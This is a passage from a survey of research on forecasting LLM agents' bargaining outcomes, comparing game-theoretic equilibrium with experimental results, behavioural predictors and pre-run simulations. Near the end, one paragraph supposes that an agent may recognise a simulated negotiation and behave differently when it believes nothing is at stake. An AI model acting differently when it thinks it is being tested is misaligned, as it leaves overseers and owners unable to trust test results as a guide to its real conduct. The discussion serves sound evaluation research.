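The stronger models wrote better contracts but took longer to agree, so after accounting for delay, the three tiers' shares of the surplus were within three percentage points of each other. Tier was also a poor predictor of how individual models performed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the baseline tier, agreed after 2.45 rounds on average and captured 79.3% of the surplus after delay, while Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, took 3.75 rounds and captured 50.8%.

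Nearly all the loss-making deals came from the two models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini made such deals in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In about four out of five loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

Liang and Xu attribute the agents' delays to the sellers' opening offers. When the seller makes the first offer, it proposes about 60 units on average, which is halfway between the two levels of demand and suits neither kind of buyer. Buyers that make the first offer do much better, asking for about 78 units when demand is high and 42 when it is low.

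But this can't be the main cause, because talks took about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds on average) as when the seller did (2.99), whereas in equilibrium a buyer that opens gets a deal immediately. The agents kept haggling, presumably over the payment, even after the buyer's opening offer had largely revealed its demand. They did settle sooner when delay reduced the value of a deal. Talks averaged 3.39 rounds with discounting in the prompts and 4.02 when Liang and Xu removed it.

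### The effects of patience and of moving first

Patience affected the split in the direction theory predicts, but by much less than predicted. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, LLM buyers got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. With the factors swapped, they got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium. The swap raised the buyer's share by 31 percentage points, rather than the predicted 78. All nine models reached splits closer to even than the equilibrium.

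Bergemann and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, which found that more patient human buyers also tend to pay less.

The evidence that making the first offer helps is much weaker. Buyers in Liang and Xu's experiment got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't. With complete information and the same discount factors, Rubinstein's formula gives an average difference of eight points. The comparison is rough because the agents knew that talks ended after ten rounds, and if both factors are 0.9, that limit favours the side that doesn't open. Deng and colleagues found a large advantage for the side that opened, but that side was always the seller, and Gemini may have bargained better in that role.

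In Rubinstein's model, an agent's share always rises with its discount factor, so an owner should never instruct an agent to be less patient than the owner is. Liang and Xu tested this for owners whose real discount factor was 0.9. They instructed one side to use a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. All nine models did best with 0.9 as sellers, but five did better with a lower factor as buyers. These gains are probably overestimated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't assume that an agent with more patient instructions will get its owner a better deal.

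### Finding the best trade

Bargainers with different priorities can both gain by trading one issue for another. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested whether two small Llama models from Meta would find such trades. In the basic version, the agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, while the other has the opposite values. If they split both goods equally, each gets 150 points. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200. Both deals give the agents equal scores, but to find the best one rather than settle for the obvious even split, they have to discover that their values differ.

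When the agents talked freely and reached a deal, they captured about 75% of the maximum with Llama 3.1 8B and 76% with Llama 4 Scout. An equal split of both goods gives exactly 75%. Albayaydh and Zhao then required the agents to send offers in a fixed format designed to work with Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google introduced for messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools. Neither standard checks whether an offer makes sense, so they also tested a program that checked each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it.

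The fixed format raised Llama 4 Scout's result to 83.5% but hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's. Adding the checks made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, but didn't clearly change the average. With only 30 trials per condition, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The free-form prompt also didn't include an instruction to look for trades across the two goods, so some of the difference may come from the instructions rather than the format.

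Every pair reached a deal in the fixed format. With the smaller model, 10% of free-form talks appeared to fail, but when Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts of those three talks, they found clear agreements in two that their software had missed. An earlier version of the software had put the failure rate at 30%. A forecaster using published breakdown rates should therefore check how the researchers decided what counted as a deal.

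Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Theory gives an unusually definite prediction here, because bidding one's true value is the best choice whatever the others do. The bidder with the highest value, $90, won all 30 auctions with each model, but the two models' bids were not equally predictable. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly $90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between $75 and $100. These errors lost the bidder no money because the next-highest value was only $65. Against a rival willing to pay $85, a bid of $75 would have lost a profitable purchase.

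### Using information about the other side

When two LLM agents reach a poor result, it can be hard to tell which one is responsible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by replacing one side with a program. The program has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It makes offers according to fixed probabilistic rules, and a language model puts the program's moves into words but can't change them.

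Because the researchers know these rules, they can calculate the best policy against the program. This benchmark shows how much an agent could have gained from this opponent, but it is not an equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each. The results below come from the negotiations in which a profitable deal was possible.

| Agent | Agreement | Average share of the surplus |
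|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| Simple rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 38.7% |

The best models did about 77% as well as the calculated policy. Doubao reached agreement most often but got much less than Claude. A one-line rule easily beat GPT-4o-mini. When no profitable deal existed, the models almost never made one.

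The program's tone was informative in some negotiations and not in others. Extra information can't make a rational agent do worse on average, since the agent could ignore it. Yet all 13 models got a smaller share when the tone was informative, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models conceding too much when the tone was friendly and bargaining less effectively under pressure.

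The models also learned little during the talks. They estimated the program's limit, urgency and stance after each message, and the leading models' estimates stayed equally inaccurate or got worse over ten rounds. Giving the models the correct probabilities closed 18% of the gap to the calculated policy for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.7, and made GPT-4o-mini do slightly worse. Telling Opus 4.7 the program's actual limit, urgency and stance eliminated the gap, so it could bargain well when it knew these values but not when it had only probabilities. This is a problem for theories of bargaining with private information, which assume that agents act on such probabilities.

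Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a subset of the models, using price data for 831 Amazon products, and the models ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90).

### Anchors, concessions and bargaining power

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared LLM agents with people who had bargained over the same imaginary house. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000, but neither knew the other's limit. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated with itself 100 times.

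| | Median price |
|---|---|
| People | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 |

The typical human deal divided the surplus equally, while with the last two models the buyer typically got all of it, partly because the sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early on, although their instructions told them not to. Human buyers usually held firm and then conceded quickly, whereas GPT-4.1-mini buyers conceded steadily throughout. Prices hardly changed when the agents could exchange only numbers.

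Shah and colleagues then varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. In theory, a good alternative and plenty of time should help the side that has them, or at least not hurt it. With a full description of the house in the prompt, o4-mini's median price was $226,300 when the seller was in a strong position and $235,000 when the buyer was, the reverse of what theory predicts. GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near $235,000 in all six scenarios.

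Without the description, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in every scenario. With it, the median price rose to between $230,000 and $233,800, although the extra details changed neither side's limit. These irrelevant details moved the price more than bargaining power did, within a range only $10,000 wide.

In Liang and Xu's comparison, stronger models wrote clearly better contracts and were clearly better at avoiding losses, but they weren't necessarily closer to equilibrium in how long they took or how they split the surplus. From a smaller comparison, Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models from one company aren't enough to establish that.

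### People, language models and Bayesian agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same trading game. Groups of three start with coloured chips, and each player privately values some colours more than others. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine proposals in all. The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, then repeated them with language models and with Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are programs that use each acceptance or refusal to narrow down how much the other players value each colour.

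The benchmark is the largest total gain the group could have made without leaving anyone worse off, because an exact equilibrium was too hard to compute. Players with private information could not be expected to gain that much. Bayesian agents reached 74–80% of the benchmark, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o reached 54–69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42–45%. Asking the language models to generate several proposals and pick the best one made little difference.

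The Bayesian agents had an advantage they would lack in most markets. They assumed that every other agent would accept any trade that immediately benefited it, and in these games the others were identical programs that did so.

In the games with three colours, GPT-4o reached 62% of the benchmark and people reached 59%, but they traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and got many refusals. A Bayesian agent could probably take much more from GPT-4o than from a person, which a forecaster couldn't tell from the group totals alone. Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player, so their experiments didn't test this.

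Both language models date from May 2024, so the scores are for old systems. The researchers also tried the newer but smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

### A market with real goods

In December 2025, Anthropic gave agents representing 69 volunteers a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed the volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded on the company's Slack without consulting them again. In the run that determined who actually exchanged what, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

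Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four runs, each volunteer had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. Volunteers with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

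Rubinstein's model excludes this effect because it assumes that both sides reason perfectly. If better reasoning leads to better terms, a forecast needs to account for which model each side uses. The exact amounts are less certain because Anthropic could compare only completed sales. Part of the difference may come from Opus agents being better at finding generous counterparts, rather than at bargaining.

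Some volunteers asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but Anthropic found that this had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set much higher asking prices, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this.

Such instructions may still matter. Anthropic estimates that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly $3 less to $4.50 more. This range includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus. The volunteers also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

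### How much depends on the model and the prompt

Liang and Xu used the same prompts for every model, yet the split of the surplus varied widely between companies' models. When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These differences persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't be their only cause. An equilibrium based only on the rules and payoffs can't predict the differences, because the rules and payoffs were identical.

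A model's results against itself also don't reliably predict its results against other models. When Gemini 3 Pro negotiated with itself, the buyer got 54% of the surplus. Against the flagship models from OpenAI and Alibaba, Gemini got 67% as the buyer and 48% as the seller. Alibaba's model, Qwen3-Max, got only 27% when it sold to the other two. All 1,440 negotiations between different models ended in agreement, so the choice of model affected only the terms.

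Removing the messages raised the buyer's share from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini but made no detectable difference for five of the nine models. A forecaster therefore can't apply the same correction for the communication channel to every model.

In Liang and Xu's study, the discount factors, the model's tier, the buyer's demand and the choice of who opens together explain only about 15% of the total variation in how the agents split the surplus. This may be the most useful number for a forecaster, though Liang and Xu give it little attention. They report that discount factors account for 90% of that explained variation. The remaining 85% of the total comes from differences between models within a tier, from interactions between these factors, and from the same agents making different deals under identical conditions.

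## How well can outcomes be forecast from observed behaviour?

Because the rules and discount factors explain so little of the split, a forecaster may do better by studying the agents' past behaviour. A forecaster can try to predict an agent's next move from a few logs of its past games. One with access to many agents can pair them off and record the results, or run the two agents in question against each other before the real talks begin.

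### Predicting an unfamiliar agent's next move

Shapira and colleagues tested how well a predictor can forecast an agent's responses and offers after seeing between 0 and 16 of that agent's complete games. The predictor's training data did not include the agent.

The training data came from the tournament between 13 language models. The paper reports about 64,000 games, although the counts in its table add up to 61,828. In some games the agents divided a sum that shrank with delay, and in others they haggled over a price. The test agents were the 91 from the student competition, a December 2025 hackathon with 34 teams, and they played 4,921 games. Teams revised their agents between stages, and Shapira and colleagues counted each revision as a separate agent.

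The method turns each decision into a row of a table:

1. The first columns hold the public facts of the game, such as the round number, the current offer and all earlier offers.
2. A text encoder converts the dialogue so far into numbers and adds them to the row.
3. A small language model, the "observer", reads the same public information with a prompt that asks for the decision the agent is about to make. Shapira and colleagues discard its answer and keep its hidden state, the internal numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer.
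4. TabPFN, a model built to make predictions from tables, receives up to 3,000 decisions from the tournament, the decisions from the new agent's observed games, and a marker showing which agent made each decision. It then predicts the new agent's next move without any retraining.

The first baseline used the same table without the observer's hidden state. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the new agent's past games and predicted the next move directly.

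The score for accept-or-refuse predictions is the AUC. If one picks an accepted offer and a refused offer at random, the AUC is the chance that the predictor rated the accepted one as more likely to be accepted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The score for predicted amounts is R², the share of the variation in offers that the predictor accounts for. It falls below zero if the predictor does worse than always naming the average. These are the results with 16 observed games:

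| | Accept or refuse, fixed sum | Accept or refuse, price | Next offer, fixed sum | Next offer, price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini asked directly | 0.770 | 0.785 | −0.3 | 0.506 |
| Table without observer | 0.791 | 0.803 | 0.622 | 0.857 |
| Table with best observer | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.676 | 0.862 |

The observers helped with three of the four tasks but made almost no difference to predictions of price offers, which the earlier offers already predicted well. On a $10,000 split, one observer cut the typical error in predicting the next offer from $552 to $473. The observer models have one to two billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the method takes little compute.

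Asking the observer directly what the agent would do worked badly. In the fixed-sum games, the observer's estimated probability of acceptance scored 0.585 when used alone, compared with 0.701 for its hidden state. A forecaster who only asks a chatbot how a negotiation will go is probably missing much of the relevant information the model contains.

How much an agent's past games improved the forecast depended on the type of negotiation. With no games by the new agent, the best AUC was already 0.808 for price haggling but only 0.666 for fixed-sum bargaining. Removing the marker that identified the agent's own games lowered the fixed-sum score from 0.831 to 0.779 and barely changed the haggling score. The hackathon agents all ran on closely related models, so the predictor mostly used the marker to learn the effect of each team's hidden prompts and code.

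The R² figures are medians because the predictions for some agents were very wrong in a few games, and those errors would have dominated an average. Shapira and colleagues also left out agents that made few offers or hardly varied them, so the price column for offers is based on only 20 agents.

### From one move to a whole negotiation

This predictor lacks several things needed to forecast the final price. One is the opening offer, which it can't predict because round one has no earlier offers to work from, but which may be the most informative move. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase and found that the final agreements followed the first proposed price much more closely than the agents' real priorities. An observer should therefore wait for the first offer if possible, and may gain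 less from working out what each side privately wants.

The predictor also treats an agent that walks away the same as one that refuses and keeps talking. That makes sense for predicting acceptance, but forecasting breakdown requires telling them apart.

The AUC measures only whether a predictor ranks decisions in the right order. A predictor that gave every accepted offer a 90% chance of acceptance and every refused offer an 80% chance would score a perfect 1, even though its probabilities for the refused offers would be far too high. Such errors compound over several rounds. If an agent accepts each offer with probability 30%, it will refuse five offers in a row about 17% of the time. A predictor that puts the acceptance probability at 40% would forecast about 8%.

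Polanski and Sikora (2025), in *What can we learn from applying machine learning to bargaining?*, used human data to move from predicting single moves to simulating whole negotiations. They fitted a model that estimates the probability of each demand a person might make, then used it to build one program that imitates people and another that responds optimally to the imitator. Games between these programs produce complete outcomes. A forecaster could do the same with two LLM agents, but would need a model of each, and small errors could lead the simulated talks into situations that the real agents never reached in the data.

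### Payoff tables over whole agents

Sometimes the forecaster doesn't know which agents will meet, because the owners haven't chosen them yet. Each owner's best choice depends on what the other side is likely to use, so the choice of agent is itself a game. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers estimate this game's payoffs from simulations and then look for its equilibria.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied empirical game-theoretic analysis to agents dividing a set of items that each side values differently, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025). They started with nine LLM variants, along with agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that follow simple hand-written rules. In this kind of analysis, researchers run the pairings repeatedly and enter each side's average gain in a table. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a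 survey of the method, notes that filling in the whole table takes time proportional to the number of combinations. Nine agents have 45 pairings, counting each agent against itself. If each agent also comes with three different prompts, there are 378.

An invented example with two agents shows how to make a forecast from the table. The surplus is $100, and each entry in the table is an owner's average gain.

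| Owner's agent | Other side uses flexible agent | Other side uses tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | $48 | $34 |
| **Tough** | $54 | $30 |

A tough agent earns more than a flexible one when the opponent is flexible, and less when the opponent is tough. In the symmetric equilibrium, 60% of owners choose the tough agent, and either choice earns $39.60 on average. Two owners together get an average of $79.20 of the $100, so if breakdown is the only source of waste, about 21% of talks fail.

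The averages come from a limited number of runs, so the equilibrium calculated from them is uncertain too. Smithline and colleagues measured this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew a new set of results for each cell at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the averages and the equilibrium. They repeated this many times, and the spread of the recalculated equilibria shows how much the equilibrium could vary by chance.

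That spread can be wide. Suppose the $30 in the example comes from 100 talks between two tough agents, where 60 ended in an equal split and 40 failed. Most resampled averages will then lie between $25 and $35. A hundred runs per cell would not be enough to forecast this market, because the equilibrium share of tough agents falls to 43% if the average is $26, while every owner chooses the tough agent if it is $34 or more.

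Smithline and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best combination of total gains and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. Both models are now old, and a more durable finding is that a rigid rule called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. An equilibrium covers only the agents included in the analysis, so an analyst who left out this simple rule could have overrated the Gemini and Claude models. *CoopEval* (2026) contains similar tables for social dilemmas, in which each player chooses a language model to play for it.

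The bootstrap accounts for chance in the runs, but it can't show whether owners choose agents as the equilibrium requires. Many firms will use whichever model they already pay for. In that case a forecaster should combine the individual cells with data on which agents firms use, and can ignore the equilibrium.

If a model is too new to be in any table, its general ability is a rough guide to how it will negotiate. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and finds that more capable models increase the joint gains but take more of the surplus from weaker opponents. Gaps in ability mattered less in bargaining over treaties than in dividing items or setting a shared budget.

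### Equilibrium against behavioural models

Few studies compare equilibrium with rival forecasts on games chosen in advance. Manning and Horton (2026) did so in *General Social Agents*, though they predicted people's behaviour. In each game, two players each pick a whole number, receive points for their own number, and may earn a bonus that depends on both numbers, for example if one is exactly three lower than the other. By varying the range, the points and the bonus rule, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games. They drew 1,500 at random and, after exclusions, had choices from 4,249 people, about three per game.

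The equilibrium forecast used a modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, which relies partly on risk dominance to pick one equilibrium. The procedure was often needed because only 467 of the 1,487 games for which it gave an answer had a single symmetric equilibrium, and one game had 10,051.

The main alternative was a set of GPT-4o agents whose prompts described different depths of strategic reasoning. Manning and Horton had set the mix of prompts months earlier, using the choices of fewer than 200 people in a related game. They also tested the cognitive hierarchy model, in which some players choose at random and the others respond to players who think fewer steps ahead, and GPT-4o without special prompts.

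Each forecast assigned a probability to every possible number, and its score depended on the probability it assigned to the numbers people chose. The table shows how many times as much probability the specially prompted agents assigned to those choices, on average, as each alternative did.

| Alternative forecast | Advantage of the prompted agents |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every number | 1.22 |
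| Harsanyi–Selten equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o without special prompts | 1.54 |

Dividing 1.38 by 1.22 gives about 1.13, so the even spread also outperformed the equilibrium. Manning and Horton don't dwell on this comparison, but it is the most discouraging one for anyone forecasting from equilibrium alone.

The equilibrium's forecasts were weak partly because they were overconfident. In 59% of the games, they put all the probability on one number. To avoid an infinite penalty for a wrong forecast, Manning and Horton assumed that 20% of play was random. With ten options, such a forecast then gives 82% to one number and 2% to each of the others. It beats an even spread only if it is right more than about 43% of the time. The prompted agents kept their advantage when Manning and Horton changed the 20% to 5%, 10% or 30%.

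These scores don't carry over directly to AI agents. The people were playing an unfamiliar game once, without offers or counter-offers. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare LLM agents with people in strategic games. It describes the direction of the difference as strikingly consistent, with the LLMs being fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium. But these tendencies can lead to different forecasts. When a seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in the running example, fairness suggests $150 and subgame perfect equilibrium suggests $200. The size of the difference between LLMs and people also couldn't be extracted from most of the published summaries, so a forecaster can't use the review to correct a prediction made for humans.

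### Running the actual agents beforehand

If the forecaster has copies of both agents, the most direct method is to run the negotiation many times and count the outcomes. Anthropic's employee market shows that this is possible even with a whole market, since it included two parallel runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented every volunteer.

Error from chance is easy to control by running more negotiations between copies of the agents. With 200 runs and a true breakdown rate of 10%, the estimate will usually be within about four percentage points of the true rate. If 300 runs produce no breakdowns, the true rate is probably below 1%. But more runs don't correct the error that arises when the copies differ from the agents that will do the bargaining.

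A simulated agent usually differs from the real one because the real agent's prompt is hidden. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) state in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that their results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model. A forecaster who doesn't know the seller's prompt can simulate several plausible ones and use past logs to estimate how likely each is. Suppose a simulated seller refuses $160 in 90% of runs when its prompt sets a floor of $170, and in 30% of runs when it doesn't. If the real seller refused $160 in three separate negotiations, and the two prompts seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 27 to 1 that its prompt sets the floor. This method works only if at least one of the simulated prompts is close to the real one.

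A provider can also replace the model behind an agent without the agent's owner changing anything. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations differ in how much they cooperate, so a simulation with last year's model could predict the wrong terms. Older data can still be useful. All the Gemini models in Shapira and colleagues' tournament were older than the ones behind the hackathon agents, yet the predictor did much better than chance before it had seen any of the hackathon agents' games.

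Outcomes become harder to forecast when one of the parties uses the forecast to negotiate. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyses games in which one agent can give up some of its payoff to simulate another and learn what it will do. If a buyer's owner runs the seller's agent and finds that it always accepts $120 in the last round, the buyer can wait for that price. A seller's owner who expects this has a reason to set a minimum price of $150 shortly before the talks, which would make the buyer's simulations out of date. An outside observer who keeps the forecast private doesn't create this problem.

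Agents that choose at random are harder to exploit, because simulating them reveals their probabilities but not what they will do this time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) finds that simulation can still increase cooperation in some games that require trust, for instance when the simulating player can choose a level of trust between none and full. In that case, simulation does not increase cooperation if the other player sees the chosen level before moving.

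A simulation may also give a misleading forecast because the agent recognises it as a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) assumes that an agent inside a well-built simulation cannot distinguish it from reality. A test with invented company names and no working payment system may not meet that standard. If an agent concedes more readily when it recognises that nothing is at stake, the simulated prices will be biased, and running more simulations will not remove the bias.

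### Scoring three forecasts

In the running example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, Rubinstein's formula gives a price of $171.43 when the seller opens. A second forecast spreads the probability evenly over all prices from $100 to $200. A third comes from running the two agents against each other 200 times. The simulated results and the 20 "real" outcomes in this table are invented, so they show how to score forecasts but not which method is best.

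| Outcome | Theory | Even spread | Simulation | Real outcomes (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1 |
| $100–119 | 0% | 20% | 3% | 1 |
| $120–139 | 0% | 20% | 15% | 3 |
| $140–159 | 0% | 20% | 50% | 8 |
| $160–179 | 100% | 20% | 25% | 6 |
| $180–200 | 0% | 20% | 5% | 1 |

As in Manning and Horton's test, the score is the average logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The theoretical forecast and the even spread both give breakdown zero probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single breakdown would give both a score of minus infinity. The remedy is again to keep 80% of each forecast and spread the other 20% equally over the six outcomes. The theoretical forecast then gives 83.3% to its own band and 3.3% to each of the other five outcomes.

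Converted back from logarithms, the typical probability given to the real outcomes was 8.8% for theory, 17.7% for the even spread and 22.8% for the simulation. Theory came last because it put almost all its probability on one band, and 14 of the 20 outcomes fell outside it, although that band was the second most common. With one breakdown among the outcomes, theory would have needed at least 11 deals in its band, instead of six, to beat the even spread.

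The ranking of the methods depends on what the forecast is for. The even spread and the simulation both give a single-price forecast of about $150, which misses the agreed prices by about $14 on average, compared with $20 for the theoretical price. The simulation would therefore add nothing for an owner who only needs one figure for a budget. It would help an owner who wants to know the chance of paying $160 or more, because it puts that chance at 30% while the even spread puts it at 40%. In the invented outcomes it was 35%, halfway between the two.

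Twenty negotiations are also too few to establish whether the simulation forecasts better than the even spread. The simulation gave the actual outcomes 1.29 times as much probability as the even spread did, but scores vary so much between negotiations that the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.97 to 1.7. With 80 negotiations and the same pattern of results, the interval would be roughly half as wide on a logarithmic scale and would no longer include 1.
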